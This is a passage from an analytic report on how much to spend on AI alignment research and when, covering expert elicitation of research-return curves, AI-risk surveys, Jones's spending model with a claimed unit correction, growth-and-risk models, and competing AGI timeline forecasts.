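The expert's two answers leave the marginal return at 1,000 researcher-years uncertain by a factor of eight, with the log-uniform curve giving the highest return and the logistic in R the lowest. At 10,000 researcher-years, the order is reversed. A funder who picks the wrong shape will therefore misjudge how much the next grant is worth and whether grants will be worth more later.

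Errors in the answers themselves matter much less. If the expert had said 5 or 15 percent instead of 10 at 1,000 researcher-years, each curve's marginal return there would change by less than a third. An interviewer with limited time should ask a third and fourth question rather than check whether the first answer was 10 or 12 percent.

Some questions separate the curves better than others. On the logistic in R, the chance of success would be 90 percent with 19,000 researcher-years and 8 percent if nobody had ever worked on alignment. An expert who finds either number absurd has ruled that curve out. The other two curves are hard to tell apart because they agree at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years and differ by only about four points at 2,000 and 20,000. Few people can tell an 18 percent chance from a 22 percent chance by introspection. Good questioning might therefore reduce the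 uncertainty from a factor of eight to a factor of two, but I doubt it could reduce it much further.

The log-uniform and logistic in log R curves also differ in the tails. The log-uniform curve gives no chance of success below 560 researcher-years, while the logistic in log R still gives about 1 percent at 100. Asking the expert about very small amounts of research might help to choose between the curves, if the expert takes chances that small seriously.

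### The plan of the Global Priorities Project

Cotton-Barratt's group, the Global Priorities Project, planned a larger exercise of this kind. It proposed to the Future of Life Institute that it build a model of how cost-effective extra resources for AI safety would be, and described estimating the parameters as a major part of the work. The group planned to take timelines from existing forecasts and elicit other inputs from experts.

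It had a more unusual idea for nearsightedness, which was to look at how well people had predicted which strategies would help with a coming challenge. One could, for example, collect proposals people made in the 1980s for dealing with climate change and count how many still looked useful thirty years later. That would give a rough estimate of n(t), the share of early work that still counts, without asking anyone about AGI. The method's weak point is the choice of comparisons, since nobody knows whether alignment is more like climate change or computer security.

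The group meant to combine everything into a joint probability distribution, which is better than a list of separate estimates because the inputs are related. For instance, if AGI comes soon, today's research is more likely to be relevant and the total stock of research will be smaller. No such distribution seems to have been published, and Cook and Corlouer didn't use one in 2022.

### What researchers have answered about AI

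*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) came closest to asking about a success curve. Bensinger approached about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. He asked how likely it was that the future would be far worse than it could have been because of humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research".

To make "enough" concrete, he described an alternative world. Well before AGI, ten thousand top researchers, run as emulations of human brains, work together on technical safety for 200 subjective years, and nothing else changes. The answer to his question is then roughly how much higher the success curve is at two million researcher-years than at the amount of research that will actually happen. The median answer was 20 percent and the mean about 30 percent.

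The median implies a slope of roughly 2.6 points per doubling if returns are logarithmic and the field would otherwise have 10,000 researcher-years behind it when AGI arrives. Going from 10,000 to two million researcher-years takes between seven and eight doublings, and the gap is 20 points. A starting stock of 1,000 gives 1.8 points per doubling, and one of 100,000 gives 4.6. All three are far below the 13 points per doubling in the report's worked example. But the curve may well level off long before two million researcher-years, in which case the early doublings would be worth more than these averages.

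The respondents' comments are at least as informative as their numbers, because they show how hard it is to hold everything else fixed. One person thought that a world with such a huge technical effort would also work much harder on governance and ethics, and didn't know how to remove that effect. Another took the brain-emulation story to mean that civilisation was willing to pause AI and sacrifice competitiveness, and thought this willingness would remove most of the risk. A third said the answer depended on whether the 10,000 researchers would build the AGI themselves or hand a blueprint to somebody who might ignore it. One respondent pictured an effort that was merely much better than the present one.

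Bensinger also asked about the chance of a drastic loss because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent, 10 points higher than the median for too little research. One respondent answered 20 percent for too little research and 90 percent for unintended behaviour, explaining that technical research is necessary but that much else is needed too. On that person's curve, the chance of success stays low even with two million researcher-years. Individual answers to the question about research ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent.

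Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Respondents gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 23 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, whatever the reason. This total should be higher than the risk from too little research alone, but the median was half of Bensinger's for that narrower risk. Different people answered the two surveys and the definitions of catastrophe differed, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent. Still, a funder shouldn't subtract one survey's answer from another's to find a slope, because surveys of much the same community can differ by a factor of two in the wrong direction.

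More recent estimates vary the time available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans, A to E, that need progressively less political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time. Under Plan C, a leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team with little computing power inside a company, and under Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

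This 68-point gap is large compared with Bensinger's median of 20, but it reflects differences in much more than research. Under Plan A, AI development is also slower, governments cooperate, and companies can delay a dangerous system. A philanthropist could double the number of alignment researchers without moving the world out of Plan D. Greenblatt's figures suggest that the same research might achieve more with political backing, which would mean a different success curve for each plan. An elicitation could test this by asking experts about two amounts of research under each plan. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

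The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* varies the speed of AI progress instead. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society and policymakers have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Assuming capabilities advance rapidly, experts attributed about two thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI. The institute could apply the same design to research effort by asking each forecaster to estimate the risk at, say, 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 researcher-years, with the speed of progress held constant.

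Nobody appears to have published a survey of expert estimates of the chance of success at several levels of research and several arrival dates. The Future of Humanity Institute's estimates in 2015 were ratios between two scenarios. One advocate of a controlled takeoff has described a survey in progress that would plot the chance of alignment success against years of lead time. Its results would be useful for policy because they would show how much people believe a delay would help, but funders would still have to guess how much an extra researcher adds.

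Experts can also estimate D by comparing alignment with problems that people have already solved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* begins with a scale that compares alignment with other problems, assesses how hard each of those problems was, and estimates how much work alignment has received so far. It then compares progress in alignment with progress on the other problems after similar effort. An expert may find this easier than estimating a number of researcher-years from scratch.

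Comparisons are only useful if their units are clear, though. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, most of whom built and tested hardware. Someone who says that alignment is "as hard as Apollo" could mean tens of thousands of researcher-years or several million. At 13 points per doubling, that difference would change the success probability by more than 80 points.

### Energy research as a test case

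Energy is the nearest field where researchers have asked experts for a returns curve and then seen some of the results. In a 2012 study of solar power, the economist Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked 16 European experts what solar electricity would cost in 2030. Each expert answered for three levels of public research funding in the European Union: the current budget, 50 percent more, and double.

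Laura Díaz Anadón and colleagues put similar questions about nuclear power to 30 American and 30 European experts, also in a 2012 study. Almost all of the experts recommended large increases in government research, typically to two or three times the current level. Most expected the extra research to have only a modest effect on costs, and thought the gains would come in safety, waste management and the use of uranium. An interviewer who had defined success as cheap electricity would have concluded that nuclear research was hardly worth funding, even though almost all of the experts wanted much more of it.

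Erin Baker, Bosetti, Anadón and colleagues (2015) later brought together thirteen such surveys, covering five energy technologies. They first had to convert the answers to common assumptions, because the original teams had used different dates, budgets and definitions. Experts expected costs to fall further with more research. Anyone dividing a budget also needs to know which technologies would benefit most from extra money, but there was little agreement on this among experts or between surveys.

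Meng and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others came from simple statistical models that extrapolate costs from the passage of time or from cumulative production. The models' forecasts were more accurate overall. Both sets of forecasts underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because policy and markets changed the whole energy sector in ways that past trends didn't capture. In forecasts for 2030, the experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the models, which suggests overconfidence.

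Statistical extrapolation beat the experts where a long series of prices existed, but alignment has no such series, so the better method isn't available. The comparison also tested how low costs would fall, not how much extra research would lower them. Europe had only one research budget in each year, and nobody can observe what solar power would have cost in 2019 if governments had spent twice as much, so even in energy nobody has checked the slope directly. An expert could have predicted the actual cost perfectly and still have been badly wrong about the return to research.

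### Why one outcome cannot score the curve

*Forecaster calibration* is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If someone assigns a 70 percent probability to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them happen, that person is well calibrated at 70 percent. Checking calibration takes many events, so the arrival of AGI, which will happen only once, is not enough to check it.

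The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI goes well, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. But a good outcome is only 1.8 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, so it is weak evidence that the first was more accurate. Distinguishing reliably between a true chance of 50 percent and one of 60 percent would take around 200 independent arrivals of AGI.

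The slope is even harder to test. Suppose AGI arrives when the field has done exactly 10,000 researcher-years. All three curves in the example gave 50 percent there, so they get the same score whatever happens. But the value of one more researcher-year at that point differs across the curves by a factor of three and a half, and its value at 1,000 differs by a factor of eight. Even a perfect record of one arrival can't show which value is right at either point.

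### Benchmarks and milestones

A funder could instead trust people who have done well on related questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, predicted AI progress. The specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the specialists had assigned probabilities of 21 to 44 percent to the results that models achieved, and the superforecasters had assigned 7 to 20 percent.

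In all these errors, both groups underestimated the pace of progress. This is a reason to move AGI timelines earlier, but it is little help in estimating the success curve. People who underrate AI's progress in mathematics may also underrate how much AI will help with alignment research, or how soon they will need that research. The institute also found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how worried they were about long-term risk, so a funder who kept only the most accurate forecasters would still have both optimists and pessimists.

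Sarma and colleagues are cautious about such records for a similar reason. Someone may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given test next year but poorly calibrated on when AI will match general human ability. AI researchers know the subject but have no special skill in forecasting, while superforecasters usually have the skill but don't know the subject, and there is no evidence on how to weight the two groups. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The benchmarks are also flawed, because developers train towards them and the test questions can leak into the training data.

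Milestones in alignment itself would be closer to the target. For example, experts could forecast whether, by the end of 2028, an outside team can find a hidden goal deliberately trained into a large model, within a fixed time and without being told what to look for. They could make this forecast for two levels of funding, and the forecast for the level that actually occurs would be scored within a few years. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions in general, since a decision-maker can't tell from a bare 20 percent chance of some event whether a particular action would change it.

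A milestone splits the marginal return into a part that events can check and a part that they can't. Let m(R) be the chance of reaching the milestone with research R, a the chance that AGI goes well if researchers reach it, and b the chance if they don't. If research affects the outcome only through the milestone:

Q′(R) = m′(R) × (a − b)

Suppose that 100 extra researcher-years raise the chance of reaching the milestone from 40 to 45 percent, and that AGI has a 60 percent chance of going well with the milestone (a) and a 40 percent chance without it (b). The extra work then adds 5 × 0.2, or 1 percentage point, to the chance that AGI goes well. By comparing forecasts with results over many milestones, funders could learn whether experts overestimate the effect of funding. They would still have to rely on the experts' judgment for the 20-point gap between a and b. That gap is easy to overestimate,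 because milestones are often reached when the problem is easier, and AGI might then have gone well without them.

Even the part that can be checked against events needs care, because each milestone, like the energy forecasts, is observed under only one budget. A large funder could get around this by randomly giving some teams a standard grant and others twice as much, among proposals too close to rank. It could ask experts in advance how the results would differ, and have judges score the work without knowing each team's grant size. The comparison would measure the return to a larger grant for one team, but would miss effects on the wider field, such as one team solving a problem that another had been stuck on.

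### Growth of the field and its output

The remaining check is to compare how fast the field has grown with what it has produced. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people were working on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These counts come mainly from organisations that explicitly work on AI safety, so they miss many academics and some company staff whose work would qualify.

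If the technical field doubled every three years throughout its history to reach 600 people in 2025, it had accumulated about 2,600 researcher-years by then, half of them in the previous three years. Another five years of such growth would bring the total to roughly 8,200 by 2030, whereas the report's worked example assumed 2,000. With logarithmic returns at the same 13 points per doubling, an extra researcher-year would be worth only about a quarter as much at 8,200 as at 2,000, which would remove a good part of the case for concentrating on early arrival.

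Spending on the field has apparently grown faster than the number of people in it. Cook and Corlouer's figures imply spending of about $40 million in 2022, roughly a ninth of what Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025, though the later figure covers more kinds of work and some of it will pay for several years. An expert who measures the research stock in dollars will therefore think the field has doubled more times than one who measures it in people. An interviewer who doesn't specify the unit will get a mix of answers, some based on dollars and some on people.

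Output is much harder to measure than input, because many new papers may leave the chance of success unchanged. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect alignment to fail as a baseline for progress. Reassessing the same list every few years would give a rough measure of progress over time, especially if several judges with different views did it independently. The judges would have to weight the items, since a single unsolved one might be fatal.

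It is also hard to tell how much progress came from adding researchers. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of technical researchers roughly doubled, but language models also became much better, which gave researchers more realistic systems to study and better tools to study them with. If alignment advanced in those years, some of the progress was due to better models, and a smaller field would have benefited from them too. Comparing subfields that grew at different rates might help separate the two effects, though people tend to move into a subfield because it has already started to make progress.

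## How much a whole economy should spend on reducing AI risk

The spending models of 2020 to 2022 are about when a funder should spend an existing endowment. A society also has to decide how large the budget should be, because it can always raise more by consuming less. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much consumption people should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

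Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount.

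US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, this comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. That is the most an economy should spend to remove the whole risk, so the right amount depends on how much of the risk the spending removes.

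### Jones's model

The model has one period of T years, with a single chance of catastrophe at the end. In the baseline, T is 10. People divide their income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x, to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the well-being they get from consumption, V is the value of the life they still have ahead of them, β discounts the future, and δ(x) is the chance of catastrophe. The success curve, Q, is therefore 1 − δ(x). Jones assumes that:

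δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × exp(−αx)

- δ0 is the risk with no spending, 1 percent in the baseline.
- φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, 0.5 in the baseline.
- α is the effectiveness of spending. Jones sets it through ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate, using α = −T × ln(1 − ξ). His baseline for ξ is 0.5.

In the baseline, spending an entire year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The curve relating spending to risk reduction has no flat stretch at the start, so the first dollar always reduces risk the most.

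People should increase spending until the last dollar is worth as much for safety as for consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

If s is the share of income they spend on safety, this becomes:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The elasticity η is the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending, and v, which is about 180, is the value of remaining life divided by yearly consumption. Using deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for the risk, Jones estimates that the economy should spend 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing AI risk.

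### The results and a problem with units

The middle column shows Jones's results when one input changes at a time. The last column corrects a mismatch of units.

| Case | Jones's optimum, share of GDP each year | Optimum with the cost counted for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
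| Less effective spending, ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0 |
| More effective spending, ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. The model's optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or more than one and a half years' GDP in total. But spending one year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life.

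The discrepancy comes from the length of the period. Jones values remaining life at 180 years of consumption, but a period in the model lasts ten years, so the figure should be 18 periods. As written, his equation counts ten years of protection but only one year of cost, and solving it that way reproduces the published figures. With the full cost counted, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline buys protection worth about 42 cents, so optimal spending is zero. The rough figure of 1.8 percent falls to about 0.18 percent.

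Over a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. Jones's 8.3 percent of GDP is therefore the right answer for an initial risk of 5 percent, and his 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent. These two risks are the medians from the survey, so the surveyed researchers' estimates can still justify very large spending, but a risk of 1 percent can't with Jones's other baseline inputs.

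To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations for each of three set-ups. He drew δ0, φ, ξ, T and the value of life from uniform distributions.

| Set-up | Average optimum, share of GDP | Runs where the optimum is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk between 0 and 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| The same, with one future generation counted | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
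| Initial risk between 0 and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

These results have the same problem. A rough recalculation with consistent units gives optimal spending of zero in more than 80% of the runs in the first row and about half of those in the last. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

The first and last set-ups count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the distant future, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

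### The effectiveness of spending

The value of a life and average consumption come from official figures, and the size of the risk comes partly from surveys. Jones has no data for ξ, the effectiveness of spending, so he draws it from between 0 and 0.99, with 0.5 as the baseline.

In Jones's results, optimal spending rises from 7.2 to 15.8 percent of GDP as ξ goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then falls to 12.5 percent at 0.8. The optimum is lower at both ends because people are better off keeping their money when spending achieves little, and can remove most of the danger cheaply when it works very well. At 0.8, society spends less than in the baseline but removes 87 percent of the removable risk instead of 67 percent.

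The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. Jones writes this condition approximately as:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. It is 0.6 in the baseline, so the left side equals 3 and spending looks well worthwhile. By his calculation, ξ or φ would have to be five times smaller, or the initial risk ten times smaller, before society should spend nothing. But with consistent units, T drops out and the left side is only 0.3. The exact version of the condition then favours spending only if a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 81 percent of the removable risk.

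In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, on reducing AI risk. That is a little under $300 for each American, which is worth paying if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 3 in 100,000. His baseline curve implies a reduction of about 1.2 in 100,000. The spending is therefore justified only if it works about two and a half times as well as he assumed, or if the risk is that much larger.

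### Why a richer society might be safer

Jones's 2025 model takes the economy's growth as given. His earlier paper, *Life and Growth* (2016), lets people choose how fast the economy grows. Each new idea raises consumption but carries a tiny chance of killing huge numbers of people. Under many standard assumptions about preferences, people eventually choose safety over growth, and the optimal growth rate can fall to zero.

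As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and extra years to enjoy it become more valuable. If researchers can also work on life-saving technology, such as cures for cancer, the return on that work rises with income and more of them should do it, as Jones explained in NBER Reporter (2013).

Standing still is safe in the roulette model because only new ideas are dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world where existing technology is already dangerous. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly risk at that level. The total risk over all time is:

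cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The chance of surviving forever is exp(−cumulative risk). Passing through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the time spent there, and so halves the cumulative risk from that level. A society that stops at any level faces the same yearly risk indefinitely, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

Faster growth reduces total risk only if later levels of technology are safe enough for survival to be possible at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. In their second model, people consume a share x of what technology allows and give up the rest for safety:

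yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

The constant k sets the scale of the risk. Early on, people consume everything and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, they value survival more and extra consumption less, so they lower x and the yearly risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern proposed for pollution.

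This requires β to be greater than α, which means a society could always lower its risk by keeping consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this condition because, without it, avoiding catastrophe would mean letting consumption fall to zero. As people get richer, the value of extra consumption must also fall faster than in the logarithmic case. Otherwise people never give up enough consumption for safety, and catastrophe is still certain eventually.

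In their illustrative simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Eventually consumption grows at 0.8 percent a year instead of the 2 percent that technology would allow, and the yearly risk falls by 0.4 percent a year.

The simulation is a poor guide to how much to spend now. Its best policy is to spend nothing on safety for roughly another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute this to the simple formula they use, and say that one with a different shape near x = 1 would justify some safety spending sooner. They also chose α and β partly to make the graph clear. If AGI arrives within those 25 years, society will have to deal with it before the extra wealth has had its effect.

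The argument for faster growth also assumes that all technologies speed up together, but a boom in AI could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems more than it speeds up alignment research. Faster growth may also not help if the danger comes from developing new technology. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk whatever the pace, going faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and stopping is safest. Training a much more powerful AI system looks more like such an experiment than like keeping an existing weapon. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive if any risky technology already exists.

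Wealth may also fail to change what governments do. In a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that even rich states might build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that the values of a powerful AI could become locked in before people realise how dangerous it is, and then they might never pay for protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

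### Whether money can buy that much safety

Skilled people and good ideas may be too scarce for spending to reduce risk at the rate Jones assumes. His baseline optimum of 15.8 percent of US GDP is about $4.7 trillion a year. At $1 million per researcher, that would pay for 4.7 million people, nearly 8,000 times McAleese's count of the technical field in 2025. Even $100 billion would pay for 100,000 researchers. Most would be new to the subject, and many would pursue the same few ideas.

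Jones's curve depends only on total spending over the period, so a decade's budget buys as much safety when spent in one year as when spent gradually. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending it all in one year buys much less safety, a problem that Jones's curve doesn't capture well.

Scarcity mostly reduces the value of later dollars, whereas a low ξ reduces the value of every dollar, so the values of ξ close to zero in Jones's simulations are an imperfect way to allow for scarcity. In his baseline, $100 billion eliminates only about 0.23 percent of the removable risk. If returns were instead logarithmic, each doubling of total spending eliminated just 1 percent of the removable risk, and the field had spent $1 billion so far, the same $100 billion would double total spending between six and seven times and eliminate nearly thirty times as much risk. Someone who doubts that trillions would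 help can therefore still have good reason to support spending the first few billion.

Society can also lower the risk without hiring researchers. In his slides, Jones suggests slowing down AI development or concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research. Most of the cost would then be lost output, as it was during the pandemic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count consumption lost to safety rules as a cost of safety. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, but consider it far too low as a measure of everything people give up for safety. An optimum of several percent of GDP therefore covers more than alignment research, which might be a small part of the total.

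Scarcity is a bigger problem in the growth models because safety efforts must keep up with technology indefinitely. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be impossible to avoid if the returns to research diminish rapidly and a larger economy is much more dangerous. Over a decade or two, society can at least train more researchers and pay for slower development in the meantime. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax could lower risk by slowing AI development even if there were too few good researchers to fund.

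## Whether to favour early or late arrival dates

After setting a budget, a society or foundation still has to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 ratios did not clearly favour either early or late dates, and his early scenario extended to 2035. By late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research the following year, while others expected similar milestones in the 2040s.

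### How wide the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published several updates to its forecasts in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Halstead gave an Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. He set both figures below his model's output to allow for things the model might have missed.

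The November update was much more dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, would arrive before 2028.

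The biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of that size by November at less than 4 percent. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

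Other people read the evidence differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether the speed-up will last. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It argues that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of task AI could complete reliably at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts implied. METR and Naam studied different companies and measured different things, so both could be right.

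The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but a funder needs dates that account for a possible slowdown. If a funder thinks a milestone has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and that there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027, the funder should plan on a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of it arriving in 2027.

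Ord points out that individual forecasters are much less certain than their headline dates suggest. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27 percent chance of arriving by then and a 10 percent chance of taking more than about 25 years. Group forecasts can also change quickly. Within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5, and the current forecast still spans a very wide range of dates.

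| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Greenblatt, as cited by Multiplier | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 50% by 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
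| Ege Erdil, as cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | 50% by 2045 |

All of these dates are judgments, including those that come out of a model, because the modellers chose the parameters. The dates also refer to different milestones, which explains part of the gap between them.

### How the success curve decides the question

Two people can agree on timelines and on how fast the field will grow, and still disagree about which arrival date deserves more work. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at an early date, when the research stock is 1,000 units, or ten years later. If the stock grows 25 percent a year, it reaches about 9,300 units by the later date.

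With logarithmic returns, the slope of the success curve is k/R. The constant k cancels, and a unit of work counts 9.3 times as much at the early date:

9,300 / 1,000 = 9.3

Now take a logistic curve with its midpoint at 10,000 units and a steepness of 0.0005. Its slope is proportional to Q × (1 − Q). The chance of success is 1.1 percent at the early date and 41.5 percent at the late one, so a unit of work counts about 22 times as much at the late date:

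(0.415 × 0.585) / (0.011 × 0.989) ≈ 22

The table shows how many percentage points another 100 units would add at each date. The logarithmic curve comes from the report's first worked example.

| Curve | Chance of success, early | Chance of success, late | Added by 100 units, early | Added by 100 units, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 7% | 49% | 1.9 points | 0.20 points |
| Logistic | 1% | 41% | 0.05 points | 1.2 points |
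| Average of the two | 4% | 45% | 0.96 points | 0.71 points |

Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would do little to settle this disagreement. On the logistic curve, work aimed at the early date would be worth as much as work aimed at the late date only if the early date had a probability of about 96 percent. Someone who trusts the two curves equally should slightly favour work aimed at the early date.

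The logistic result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the field already has 2,600 units of work at the early date, the same growth takes it to about 24,000 ten years later. Success is then nearly certain, so the curve is almost flat again, and a unit of work counts about 29 times as much at the early date as at the later one. (McAleese's head counts implied roughly 2,600 researcher-years by 2025, if that is the right unit.) The logarithmic ratio stays at 9.3 whatever the starting stock. The logistic curve also assumes that people know the difficulty to within a factor of about four, and very few can claim to.

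### The case for early dates

Greenblatt has argued that work aimed at early arrival achieves more. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, an essay in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, condenses his reasons into two. First, if AGI comes late, many more people will have worked on the problem, probably including world leaders, and existing projects will have had time to succeed. Second, if it comes soon, people can aim their work more precisely because they already know which companies and countries are likely to build it, roughly which methods they will use, and who will be in government.

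Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that it is easier to switch from early dates to late ones than the other way round. Someone who prepares for AGI in 2028 can make a new plan in 2029 if it hasn't arrived, but someone who prepares for 2040 can't go back and prepare again if it arrives earlier.

The choice also depends on how dangerous AGI seems. Delaney argues that people who think a catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the remaining danger to come from AGI arriving unusually early. People who think a catastrophe is very likely may prefer to work on late arrival, since those are the worlds where success looks possible. They are in effect using the logistic curve from the example. Delaney finds the reasons for favouring early dates slightly stronger overall and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks AGI has a 30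 percent chance of arriving.

Multiplier puts numbers on the argument. It starts with when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, since many of these will come before or after AGI arrives. Greenblatt puts 15 percent of the importance before 2029, 25 percent in 2029 to 2032, 20 percent in 2033 to 2036 and 40 percent later. The essay combines these shares with a guess that work achieves three times as much if the crucial period comes before 2029 as it does if that period falls in either of the two middle ranges, and a third as much if it comes after 2036. Rescaled to total 100 percent, the weights for the four periods are 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent.

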